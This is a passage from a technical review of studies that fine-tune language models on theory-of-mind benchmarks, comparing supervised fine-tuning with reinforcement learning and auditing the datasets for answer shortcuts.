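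| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% | −0.1 | people who miss part of a conversation |

The gains are large on the two datasets that scripts wrote from templates and small or absent on the three that language models wrote.

### Why the ToMi gain is less surprising than it looks

The ExploreToM paper describes its data as a "conceptual superset" of earlier tests. The program that generates it has ToMi's three actions and many more, so it can produce the same plots as ToMi and others that ToMi can't. It can also produce messages like Hi-ToM's, which appear only at the end of a story.

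Sclar and colleagues say this breadth helps explain why training on their data improves performance on ToMi, and they are probably right. But it also means that ToMi is hardly a new kind of task for the trained model. The training data came from nine sets of permitted actions, one of which is exactly ToMi's three actions. The model has therefore already seen ToMi's kinds of plots and learned how to find the answer, and only the names, wording and irrelevant sentences are new. This makes the 27-point gain closer to an in-distribution result than to evidence that the model could handle another kind of false belief, such as one caused by a misleading label.

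Some of the gain may also come from learning the conventions of template stories. In a small test for the 2023 paper, Sclar and colleagues gave 20 people a ToMi story in which Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard and then goes to the kitchen. Oliver, still in the front yard, moves the object to another container. ToMi's official answer is that Ethan thinks the object is in the basket. 80% of people agreed when the object was a hat moved to a box, but only 20% agreed when it was an apple moved to a pantry, presumably because a pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, where Ethan would notice the apple. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned on ToMi may make the same reasonable inference and be marked wrong. Training on thousands of program-written stories could teach it to ignore where pantries usually are, which would raise its ToMi score without improving its reasoning about beliefs.

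The gain on Hi-ToM is harder to explain this way, because many Hi-ToM questions are more deeply nested than anything in the training data. The gain may also depend on the model or the set-up. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ExploreToM, and the model's Hi-ToM score fell from 43.6% to 34.2%.

### The smaller gains, and FANToM

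BigToM is a better test of whether the training generalises, because its stories don't involve people walking in and out of rooms. Accuracy on BigToM rose from 75% to 81%, which removed about a quarter of the errors, compared with more than four fifths on ToMi. The 6-point gain could come from somewhat better belief tracking. It could also come from learning to give short answers, since changing how models answered made as much difference in Shapira and colleagues' tests. Separate scores for BigToM's true-belief, false-belief and control items would help distinguish these explanations.

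Xu and colleagues' direct training on OpenToM raised the average of seven F1 scores, three of which are for second-order questions, from 0.36 to 0.73. Training on ExploreToM raised a different Llama model's OpenToM score from 0.39 to 0.46, about a fifth as much. This comparison is rough because the models and perhaps the averaging differ. But a small model could clearly learn a lot about OpenToM that training on ExploreToM didn't teach it.

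Sclar and colleagues think length is the likely problem on FANToM, since their training items had at most 300 tokens, far fewer than a full FANToM conversation. This is plausible because even the shortened FANToM conversations, which contain only the part around one person's absence, average about 430 tokens.

These scores are weak evidence, though. A starting point of 0.3% is typical of FANToM's strict combined measure. If these scores use that measure, the model could have become much better at single questions without a visible change in its score. The fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is also far too small to count as harm. A loss is easier to detect when the starting score is higher. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, a model scored 27% on FANToM before training on ExploreToM and 14.5% afterwards.

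Some of ExploreToM's stories include people discussing a topic while others are absent, followed by questions about who knows of it, so a complete lack of conversation in the training data can't explain the result. However, each discussion is a single event in a list (a typical one would be "Anne and Charles talked about the menu"), and the model never has to find the relevant fact in a long exchange. Testing on FANToM conversations cut to under 300 tokens, with a separate score for each type of question, would show whether length is the obstacle.

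Sclar and colleagues also checked whether the training had damaged the model's other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, fell from 69% to 67%. It scored 96% both before and after training on a test of keeping track of what a user has asked for in a dialogue. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the weak results on FANToM and OpenToM.

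### Is state tracking enough?

The ExploreToM data also allowed a test of whether models need stories in which people's beliefs differ, or whether practice at state tracking is enough. Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if its answer depends on which person it is about. For example, "Where will Anne search for the apple?" is interesting if Anne saw the apple move and Beth did not. If everyone saw it move, a reader can answer by tracking only the apple.

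One study fine-tuned five models, each for one pass through 85,000 samples. In the five training sets, 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the stories had at least one interesting question, meaning one that can't be answered by state tracking. The other questions about those stories could still be answerable that way. The study found that a high share of stories with an interesting question was crucial for a high score on ToMi.

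So state tracking alone doesn't explain the ToMi gain. If it did, the models trained on stories without differing beliefs should have gained about as much. The untrained models did have a lot to learn about state tracking. On ExploreToM's hardest stories, Llama-3.1-70B answered 49% of the interesting questions correctly and only 31% of the others.

In the 0% condition, however, everyone in a story has the same belief about where an object is, and that belief is almost always true because the person who last moved the object shares it. A model trained only on these stories can learn to answer questions about where someone will look by naming the object's real location. That rule fails on false beliefs, so learning it could lower the model's ToMi score more than a lack of practice with false beliefs would. Training only on reality and memory questions would be a cleaner comparison, because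 it wouldn't teach the model that beliefs always match reality.

The result matters for anyone who generates training data automatically, because random stories rarely contain differing beliefs. Sclar and colleagues generated 1,000 random stories from ToMi's actions. With two people and two moves, only 13% of the stories had an interesting question, and 9% of all questions were interesting. The right answer differed from reality for about 6% of questions, so a model could score around 94% on such data while ignoring beliefs. Sclar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training text, such as news articles, also rarely requires a reader to track different people's beliefs separately.

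### From ToMATO to everyday social questions

The ToMATO experiment uses conversations instead of moved objects. Shinoda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions they had made the same way as the benchmark. The conversations came from 100 scenarios in four of their eight scenario collections. They tested the model on new scenarios from those four collections and on scenarios from the other four. They also used SocialIQa, a separate dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, such as why someone did something or how they would feel afterwards.

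| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMATO, same scenario collections | 50.3% | 74.6% | +24.3 |
| ToMATO, other scenario collections | 44.8% | 67.9% | +23.1 |
| SocialIQa | 63.9% | 46.7% | −17.2 |

Only the scenarios are new in the second row, which Shinoda and colleagues call out-of-domain. The same procedure produced the conversations, the answers and the wrong options. The nearly equal gains show that the model didn't merely memorise particular scenarios, but not that it can infer mental states in text from another source. The drop on SocialIQa, which Shinoda and colleagues interpret as overfitting to ToMATO, suggests that the model had become worse at a related task.

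That may be right, but the two models were tested in different answer formats. The untrained model was given the options and chose a letter, while the fine-tuned model was not given them because including them had made its performance worse. Instead, the researchers calculated the probability the model gave each option as a continuation and counted the most probable one as its answer. This could put the fine-tuned model at a disadvantage on SocialIQa, because its training favored long sentences of the form "He thinks that he feels concerned" and SocialIQa's options are short phrases.

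The change in scoring method also affects the gains on ToMATO. Shapira and colleagues found only a 5-point difference between the same two scoring methods for an older OpenAI model, so a 17-point loss probably isn't all due to format. Also scoring the untrained Llama model by each option's probability would show how much of the loss came from training.

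## Does reinforcement learning transfer better than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning transfer about equally well to closely related datasets. On less similar datasets, reinforcement learning usually harms performance less than supervised fine-tuning on answers alone, and it sometimes improves performance slightly. The evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the comparisons vary other things besides the training method.

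Researchers had a reason to expect reinforcement learning to transfer better than supervised fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with reinforcement learning on artificial logic puzzles, learned to check its own answers and then did better on competition mathematics. If reasoning practice carries over from puzzles to mathematics, it might also carry over from one false-belief dataset to another.

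### Similar gains on ToMi

Lu and colleagues trained each of their five Qwen2.5 models in two ways, once with each method, on the same 3,200 Hi-ToM-style and ExploreToM items. These are the scores on ToMi, the only separate dataset among their tests:

| Model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 29.4% | 54.3% | 77.8% |
| 1.5B | 54.1% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
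| 3B | 47.8% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| 7B | 54.7% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
| 7B, long-context version | 54.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The standard 7B model gained 19 points with reinforcement learning and 26 with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning was also far better for the smallest model. For the other three, the two methods' final scores were within a point of each other. On the infilled ExploreToM stories, the five models averaged 47% before training and 75% after either method. Lu and colleagues report one score for each model and method, so part of the 7-point gap for the standard 7B model could be variation between training runs.

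They found this surprising because supervised fine-tuning had given the models no practice at reasoning before answering. They concluded that these benchmarks may not require a model to work through anyone's mental states step by step. The models may have learned patterns in the template stories, or training may have brought out skills they already had from pretraining.

Two results fit these explanations better than they fit the gradual learning of a new skill. After supervised fine-tuning, all five models scored between 76% and 81%, although the largest has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. When Lu and colleagues used only 800 training items, the scores were still between 77% and 81%.

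Some of the gain may also come from the answer format. The untrained models had to write their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format that very small models often get wrong, while the trained models had simpler instructions. This could matter most for the 0.5B model, which scored only 29% before training.

After reinforcement learning, the smaller models largely stopped writing out their reasoning, which helps explain the tie. On Hi-ToM, the 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy doubled. At that size, both methods produced a model that does little more than name a container.

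### A large difference in arithmetic

Lu and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The 7B model scored 92.0% before reinforcement learning and 91.6% afterwards, and no model lost more than 3 points. After supervised fine-tuning, scores fell almost to zero.

Training on 3,200 short stories probably didn't erase a model's knowledge of arithmetic. The models had learned to respond with a word or a short phrase, and a small model can rarely solve a multi-step problem without writing out the steps. The test also asked for the final answer inside a box, so a model that left out the box could lose points even when its number was right.

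The ExploreToM experiment supports this explanation. Its supervised fine-tuning on short answers barely lowered the score on MMLU. MMLU questions are multiple-choice, so a model that has got used to answering immediately can still do well on them.

After supervised fine-tuning on one false-belief task, a model may score lower on another even if it understands beliefs as well as before. If the second task requires several steps of reasoning, a model that no longer writes them out will do worse.

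### Reinforcement learning on every combination of three datasets

ToMi has much in common with Lu and colleagues' training data, so it can't show how far reinforcement learning transfers. Sarangi and Salam (2026), in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, used more varied datasets. They used reinforcement learning to train seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one on each of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM and one on each combination of them. They didn't compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so their results are evidence only about whether reinforcement learning transfers at all.

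According to the first version of *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, each dataset contributed 900 training items. The Hi-ToM items left out fourth-order questions, the FANToM items had two possible answers, and the ExploreToM items used only infilled stories. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format another 0.1. The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, is similar to GRPO but compares each response with the whole training batch instead of only with other responses to the same question. Sarangi and Salam trained for ten passes through the data and kept the saved version of the model that did best on separate validation items.

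In this table, bold marks the datasets that a model trained on:

| Trained on | ExploreToM | FANToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, answers directly | 60.5% | 20.5% | 40.6% | 55.3% |
| nothing, reasons first | 57.5% | 27.0% | 44.4% | 59.2% |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9% | 18.5% | **82.9%** | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 54.4% | **91.5%** | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | **85.1%** | 14.5% | 37.1% | 60.0% |
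| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 59.5% | **93.0%** | **71.7%** | 61.8% |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | **83.2%** | 24.0% | **81.2%** | 61.2% |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | **79.0%** | **91.0%** | 42.5% | 56.9% |
| all three | **81.1%** | **92.0%** | **81.2%** | 59.4% |

The trained models wrote out their reasoning, so the fairest comparison is with the untrained model when it reasons before answering. Training on a single dataset raised the score on that dataset by 28 to 65 points. In the first three columns, eight of the nine scores on datasets the model had not trained on are lower than before training.

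None of the models were trained on OpenToM. Their scores on it ranged from 56.9% to 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. With 600 test questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so none of these changes is clear evidence of positive or negative transfer. If the baseline were the untrained model's direct answers instead, all seven models would show a gain, the largest being 6.5 points. That gain would come mostly from reasoning before answering, which the untrained model can also do when prompted.

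Although the average stayed flat, the score on OpenToM's first-order location questions rose from 79% to 90% after training on FANToM, while the score on the second-order ones fell from 44% to 41%. There were only 100 questions of each kind, and with this many models and question types, one rise of 11 points could easily be chance. If the rise is real, it would be a case of transfer from conversations to stories about objects.

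### Why FANToM fell to 14.5%

The largest loss was on FANToM after training on ExploreToM, where the score fell from 27% to 14.5%. This drop is too large to be chance with a few hundred test questions. The starting score is also odd, because guessing between two options should give about 50%. A model that scores 27% must be choosing the wrong option systematically, perhaps by assuming that everyone in the conversation knows what the reader knows.

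On this view, training on ExploreToM strengthened an existing tendency, as a conflicting shortcut would. Sarangi and Salam's scores don't show what that shortcut is. The low starting point also makes the rise to 91.5% after training on FANToM itself less impressive. A model that gets three quarters of two-option questions wrong can improve a lot by reversing its usual choice, without learning to follow who heard what.

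Training on two datasets did less harm than training on one. FANToM scores fell by 8.5 points after training on Hi-ToM and by 12.5 after ExploreToM, but by only 3 after training on both. Similarly, when Hi-ToM or ExploreToM was the dataset left out, the model trained on the other two did better than the models trained on either one. This suggests that variety makes it harder for a model to learn a rule that fits only one dataset. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the combined training sets were also twice as large, and the pattern doesn't hold for OpenToM.

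Sarangi and Salam interpret their results as narrow overfitting. That seems right for this model and amount of data, but reinforcement learning on false-belief data may not always overfit this way, since ten passes through 900 items give a model plenty of opportunity to learn their peculiarities.

### Gains that come and go during training

The first version of the paper described scores on datasets the model wasn't trained on as flat throughout training. The final version, published in July 2026, adds that scores on these benchmarks sometimes improve, but at unpredictable points in training. An improvement on one of them doesn't extend to the others.

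Improvements that appear on one untrained dataset at a time weaken the case for a shared mechanism. If the model were gradually getting better at tracking beliefs, its scores on several untrained datasets should rise together and stay up. Isolated improvements look more like side effects of other changes, such as in response length or in which option the model picks when it is uncertain.

It also means that a study's result can depend on when training stopped. Suppose a model's target score varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers save ten checkpoints and report the best target score, that score will on average be about 3 points above the model's typical score. They would report positive transfer even though training had no lasting effect. Sarangi and Salam avoided this in the table above by choosing checkpoints with validation items from the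 training datasets.

### Training on OpenToM

Zhong and colleagues report the clearest advantage for reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning with written reasoning, both on about 2,800 OpenToM questions. They chose OpenToM because their audit found no strong shortcuts in it. They then tested both models on ToMATO and ExploreToM. In a separate experiment, they trained on ExploreToM, which had failed the audit. All scores are averages of three training runs.

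| Source and target | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM to ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM to ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| ExploreToM to Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 34.2% | 35.3% |

When models were trained on OpenToM, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.9 points on ToMATO and 9 points on ExploreToM. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 10.7 points on ToMATO and raised them by 1.5 on ExploreToM. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the skills a model learns through reasoning and reinforcement learning on a dataset without shortcuts transfer to quite different benchmarks.

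When the source was ExploreToM (last row), however, both methods lowered the Hi-ToM score by 8 or 9 points. Results were similar for a 3B model and for reinforcement learning without written reasoning. So in the same laboratory and with the same model, the choice of method made a large difference with one source and almost none with the other.

Zhong and colleagues note in their appendix that the datasets also differ in their narratives, question templates and labelling schemes, so neither the gains nor the losses in score measure the transfer of theory-of-mind skill alone. ToMATO has four long options per question and OpenToM has shorter answers, so the model with supervised fine-tuning may have lost points because it was trained on a different kind of answer.

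The 9-point gain on ExploreToM was also between two datasets that use the object-moving plot. On ToMATO, which has no such plot, the gain was only 2.9 points. This is some evidence of transfer to another kind of story, but better answering habits could explain a gain that small. Sarangi and Salam's results also call for caution about the larger gain, because training on ExploreToM raised their OpenToM score by less than a point, and a shared mechanism should produce gains in both directions.

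The supervised fine-tuning model learned only from the correct answers, with no reasoning to imitate. Zhong and colleagues chose this so that both methods would use the same information, since reinforcement learning also needs only an answer key. This is a sensible comparison for someone who has an answer key and wants to know how to use it. But it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of reasoning, because the model trained with reinforcement learning also wrote out its reasoning during the test.

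### Reinforcement learning or reasoning?

To separate the effect of the training method from that of reasoning, researchers need to train four models, using each method with and without reasoning. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *TimeHC-RL* with the long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on about 7,600 questions from ToMi, Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, SocialIQa and ToMBench (multiple-choice questions about social situations). They tested on new questions from these sources, including more deeply nested ones from Hi-ToM, and on three other datasets: ToMATO, OpenToM and SimpleToM (questions about what an unaware character in a short story will do).

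| Training | Average on the training sources | Average on the three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 55% |
| Supervised, answers only | 49% | 12% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 66% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, answers only | 75% | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 78% | 58% |

Hou and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Reinforcement learning did score higher, but reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause. Reinforcement learning on direct answers still averaged 56% on the other datasets, almost as high as with reasoning.

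However, the 12% for supervised fine-tuning on answers is too low to be a failure of social reasoning, and the most likely explanation is a problem with the form of the model's answers or with the training run. The model scored 3% on OpenToM's location questions and 12% on ToMATO's first-order questions, where guessing at random among the four options would give 25%. Its score on SocialIQa fell from 77% to 25%, even though 2,000 of its training questions came from that dataset.

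The two versions with reasoning are therefore a better comparison. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the other datasets by 3 points, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 5. Most of the decline was on ToMATO, where the supervised model's scores fell by 20 to 32 points. But the supervised model learned to imitate reasoning from a different model, which had 32 billion parameters, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces reasoning that the model wrote itself. The supervised model's scores might have fallen less if it had also learned from reasoning in its own style.

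The tests were also small, with 50 questions from ToMATO, 85 from OpenToM and 120 from SimpleToM. After reinforcement learning with reasoning, the model correctly answered one fewer of ToMATO's 25 first-order questions and one more of its 25 second-order questions, which shows no sign of transfer to ToMATO. The 3-point average gain comes from SimpleToM and from OpenToM's location questions.

Hou and colleagues' own method did better, averaging 65% on the three datasets. It lets the model choose between answering immediately, briefly analysing the situation and reasoning at length. Letting the model choose gave 62% on its own. The method also adds a bonus for correct answers, meant to reward the model for doing better with the story's events in order than shuffled. But the model gets the bonus whenever its accuracy on the ordered story is more than 0.9 times its accuracy on the shuffled one,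 so a model that ignores the order completely can still get it.

### What happens when the training conditions match

The *TimeHC-RL* results suggest that reinforcement learning has a large advantage over supervised fine-tuning even on the datasets used for training. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva et al., 2026) reports almost no advantage. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on Hi-ToM, ToMi, BigToM and OpenToM, and tested them on new questions from the same datasets. Both methods used the same training examples, two passes through the data and the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

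Supervised fine-tuning on answers averaged 66.7%, and reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning averaged 67.0%. Supervised fine-tuning scored higher on ToMi and OpenToM, while reinforcement learning scored higher on Hi-ToM and BigToM. This comparison is in-distribution, so it doesn't show which method transfers better. But it suggests that differences in training settings may cause some of the large gaps between the two methods in other studies.

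Lu and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning did slightly better. Zhong and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for reinforcement learning, which did better in their study. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the methods also differ in the number and size of their training steps. A low rate might explain why Zhong and colleagues' supervised model learned less on OpenToM, where it scored 83% and the reinforcement learning model scored 89%. It is a poor explanation for the supervised model's 10.7-point loss on ToMATO, because smaller steps normally disturb a model's other abilities less.

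Oh and colleagues also replaced free-form reasoning with a single if-then rule. In BigToM's story about Noor and the swapped milk, the model might write "If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, then she will use it for the latte" before answering. With reinforcement learning, this raised the average to 74.2%. With supervised fine-tuning on rules that GPT-5 mini had written, the average fell to 61.4%, about 5 points lower than with answers alone.

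Adding reasoning to the supervised fine-tuning examples doesn't reliably close the gap with reinforcement learning, because a model can learn to write a plausible rule without learning to use it. Reinforcement learning does more to encourage using the rule, since a response earns the full reward only if the answer after the rule is correct. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the rule itself is correct, and Oh and colleagues point out that the gain could come from writing something short and structured before answering.

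### Why reinforcement learning might do less damage

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the supplied words on every item, including items it could already answer in its own way. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, only adjusts how likely the model's own responses are, so a model that already reasons step by step can keep much of its usual behaviour. This helps when the target dataset needs that behaviour.

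*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) examined how reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards perform in psychological experiments and on benchmarks. It suggests that these models do better than the models they started from because they are more robust, not because they have found new ways to reason. If so, the training elicits abilities the original models already had.

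This would explain why scores on unfamiliar datasets stay about the same or rise slightly in most of the reinforcement learning experiments. It fits less well with the drops in score on FANToM and Hi-ToM after training on ExploreToM. Those drops show that rewarding a model's own responses can also make a bad habit more consistent.

### Broader training data and other rewards

If the narrowness comes mainly from the training data, better data should help more than a different algorithm. In *ToM-Synth*, Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers shouldn't train on evaluation benchmarks at all, because this leads to narrow overfitting. They instead combined social factors systematically into 6,912 "social units" and generated four training items from each, for a total of 27,648.

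Reinforcement learning on these items improved models of several families and sizes on benchmarks of theory of mind, emotional intelligence and social common sense, and performance rose with more training data. This is the best sign so far that reinforcement learning can transfer broadly if the training data is varied enough. But the models also improved at mathematics, science and logic, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from better general reasoning rather than anything specific to beliefs.

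*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller training set with harder questions. Experts wrote 800 multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, emotions and other mental states, with details that should keep simple shortcuts from working. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% to 88% on Lu and colleagues' test questions, but below 61% on the new ones.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 700 of these questions. They rewarded the reasoning as well as the answer, out of concern that a model rewarded only for its answer could pick an option first and then invent a justification. GPT-4o judges whether the response moves in order from social cues to mental states, goals and an answer. A second model, trained on 20,000 pairs of better and worse reasoning, scores whether each step matches the story. Responses that are repetitive,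 too short or too long receive a lower reward. The weight on reasoning quality increases during training.

Both models improved on the benchmarks overall. Six of the eight benchmarks, including Hi-ToM, SocialIQa and SimpleToM, were not in the training data, and the 4B model outscored Llama-3.1-70B on all eight. Training took only 700 questions, fewer than the 900 per dataset that Sarangi and Salam used, so a small training set doesn't by itself rule out broad gains. But the two studies differ in their base models, questions and rewards, and Wu and colleagues' models also had help from much stronger models. GPT-4o scored the structure of their reasoning, and o3 wrote the reference explanations used for the pairs of better and worse reasoning. A model trained only on an answer key doesn't get this help, whatever the training method.

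## Which shortcuts do the datasets contain, and does training teach them?

Simple rules can answer many of the questions in ToMi, Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. Some of these rules work only on questions that aren't about beliefs, so they are less of a problem than their overall scores suggest. In a controlled experiment, training on ExploreToM made small models worse at Hi-ToM, but it is less certain that the models had learned a simple rule.

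Zhong and colleagues began looking for shortcuts after a model they had trained on Hi-ToM got more than 95% of third- and fourth-order questions right but only 89.5% of first- and second-order ones, which have less nesting and should be easier. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* had already reported scores that rise with order and attributed them to patterns in the data. Zhong and colleagues read some of the stories, found a rule that gave the right answer nearly every time, and then designed an audit to check eight datasets for similar rules.

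### How the audit works

The first part of the audit searches for rules. Zhong and colleagues take a small sample of questions with their correct answers, with roughly equal numbers from each question type, order and answer. A language model reads the sample and proposes rules, such as "choose the place where the object was last seen" or "choose the longest option". The researchers turn each rule into a short program that does no learning, and run it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counts as a shortcut if

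accuracy of the rule − baseline ≥ 20 percentage points

where the baseline is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. The difference must also be statistically significant. The researchers run the search three times, and one successful rule is enough for a dataset to fail.

A rule can count as a shortcut at a lower accuracy when a dataset has more answer options. With two options, guessing gives 50%, so a rule has to reach 70%. Hi-ToM has 15 options, so guessing gives about 7%, and a rule that is right on 27% of the questions could count.

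The second part looks for word-level cues, such as an option's length or how many words it shares with the story. It measures mutual information, which is how much a cue *Z* reveals about whether an option is correct, *Y*:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y))]

The sum compares how often each combination of cue and correctness occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. Dividing by the total uncertainty about *Y* gives a score from 0 (the cue doesn't help predict *Y*) to 1 (the cue fully determines *Y*). Zhong and colleagues average the scores of all the cues. A dataset fails if the average is at least 0.15.

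Suppose every question has two options, and the longer one is correct 75% of the time. Knowing which option is longer reduces the uncertainty about the answer from 1 bit to about 0.81 bits, so length scores 0.19. If the only other cue gives no information, the average score is 0.09 and the dataset passes this part of the audit, even though always picking the longer option gets 75% of questions right. The first part of the audit could still catch the problem, because 75% is 25 points better than guessing.

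ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM failed the audit. On each, the rules beat an untrained GPT-4o by more than 10 points. OpenToM and ToMATO passed, as did MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, which combine text with video.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions answerable by state tracking alone are more prone to shortcuts than, for example, questions about intentions. The eight results fit this conclusion, but OpenToM passed even though it also has many location questions.

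Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset that passes the audit may still contain shortcuts, and they estimate that language models find about 80% of the simple ones. Their supervised model lost 17 points on OpenToM when they used counterfactual rewrites of the stories, a possible sign of remaining shortcuts.

### Hi-ToM: where was the object when the first-named person left?

The rule for Hi-ToM is to name where the object was when the outermost character left. The outermost character is the one the question names first, such as Emma in "Where does Emma think Isabella thinks the pear is?" Zhong and colleagues report that this rule is right on 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones.

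The pear story from He and colleagues shows why it can work. Leaving aside the messages at the end, the pear is in the blue suitcase when Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin leave, in the blue crate when Aiden leaves, and in the red chest when Isabella leaves last.

| Where does ... the pear is? | Answer from the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emma think Isabella thinks | blue suitcase | blue suitcase |
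| Isabella think Emma thinks | red chest | blue suitcase |
| Benjamin think Aiden thinks Emma thinks | blue suitcase | blue suitcase |
| Aiden think Benjamin thinks | blue crate | blue suitcase |

Emma doesn't know about the later moves, so she has no reason to think Isabella believes the pear is anywhere but the suitcase. The rule fails on the second question because Isabella saw Emma leave before the pear moved again.

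A slightly different rule gets all four right: name the place where the object was when the *first* of the named people left. Everyone named in the question was there until then, and at least one of them missed whatever came later. The rule is a legitimate inference from the logic of the stories, but it reduces a fourth-order question to finding the earliest exit, without working through each layer. In HopToM, the test by You and colleagues, every layer depends on a different event, so finding a single exit isn't enough.

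The reported 99% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the rule as Zhong et al. describe it. The script by He et al. picks the people in each question at random, so the first-named person should be the first to leave in only a quarter of fourth-order questions. The script also decides at random whether each person moves the object. In a one-chapter story without messages, the rule should therefore be right on about 65% of second-order questions and 43% of fourth-order ones.

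The 95% is also higher than any fixed rule can score on the full released Hi-ToM dataset, because contradictions in the answer key limit such a rule to 88.5%. Zhong and colleagues may have tested a different selection of questions, or their program may have used a rule closer to the earliest-exit rule.

It also isn't obvious how to apply the rule to longer stories. Lu and colleagues print one in which Oliver leaves the playroom three times. The question asks where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is, and the official answer is the blue pantry. The tangerine is there the first two times Oliver leaves, but in the red drawer the third time. The answer fits Chloe's movements better, since she leaves the playroom while the tangerine is in the blue pantry and never comes back.

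So Hi-ToM probably has a shallow solution, but its exact form is uncertain. A model that hasn't been trained on the task tends to use a different shortcut. In tests by He et al., about 60% of GPT-4's answers to fourth-order questions matched its answer to the first-order question about the same story, whereas the correct answers to the two questions match only 22% of the time. GPT-4 seems to have often skipped the outer layers and reported what the innermost person believed, which lowers its score on Hi-ToM.

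### ExploreToM: one room, the last container and too many yeses

Two rules cover most of ExploreToM. If the question begins "In which room", name the only room in the story, or the one it emphasises most. This applies to 58% of the questions and is right on 98% of those. If the question is about a container, name the last one mentioned. This applies to the other 42% and is right on 72% of those. Together they score

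0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.72 = 0.87

or 87%. A third rule, which names the first container when the question is about the beginning, raises this to 91%.

About two thirds of the 87% comes from the room questions. If a story has only one room, someone who follows every character's beliefs perfectly will also name that room. These questions inflate the average score and teach little, but they don't reward a wrong idea about beliefs. The last-container rule is more worrying because it usually gives the object's real location, so a model can get 72% of the container questions right without tracking what any character saw.

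Trained models do better than these rules. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the 7B model scored 95.8% on ExploreToM after supervised fine-tuning. If the test had the same mix of questions as the audit, the model must have correctly answered more than half of the questions that the three rules together get wrong. It had therefore learned something beyond these rules, which could be real belief tracking, more detailed rules, or both.

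The room and container questions add up to 100%, so the audit apparently left out ExploreToM's yes/no questions. Lu and colleagues report that "yes" is the correct answer to 22% of all ExploreToM questions and "no" to only 4%, so the shortcut of always answering "yes" gives the right answer to 85% of the yes/no questions. They removed these questions from their training data because, in preliminary tests, the imbalance made it much harder for the model to learn correct reasoning.

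If one answer is more common in a dataset, a model can also look competent by always giving it. Shapira and colleagues tested 15 models on a dataset that asks whether one statement about what people think or know follows from another. Always giving the more common answer scored 63%. None of the models did better, and three scored exactly 63%, probably because they gave that answer every time.

If a model learns from ExploreToM to answer "yes", or to assume that people know where things really are, it could do badly on FANToM, where the right answer is often that someone doesn't know. This may partly explain why the FANToM score of Sarangi and Salam's model fell to 14.5% after training on ExploreToM. One could check by counting how often the model, when it answers wrongly, attributes knowledge to a person who doesn't have it.

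### ToMi and FANToM: rules for questions that aren't about beliefs

Zhong and colleagues give two rules for answering ToMi questions. If the question contains "really" or "now", answering with the last container is always right. If it contains "beginning", answering with the first container is right 98% of the time. They report that these two rules alone reach 75% on the dataset without tracking anyone's beliefs.

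But these rules work only for the reality and memory questions, which are controls, and don't apply to questions about what someone believes. Naming the first container when asked about the beginning, or the last one when asked about the present, is the right way to answer, not a shortcut.

The 75% is close to what one would expect if the rules did no better than chance on beliefs. Two of ToMi's four kinds of question are controls. Suppose they make up half of the dataset and a program guesses between two containers on the rest. It would score

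0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745

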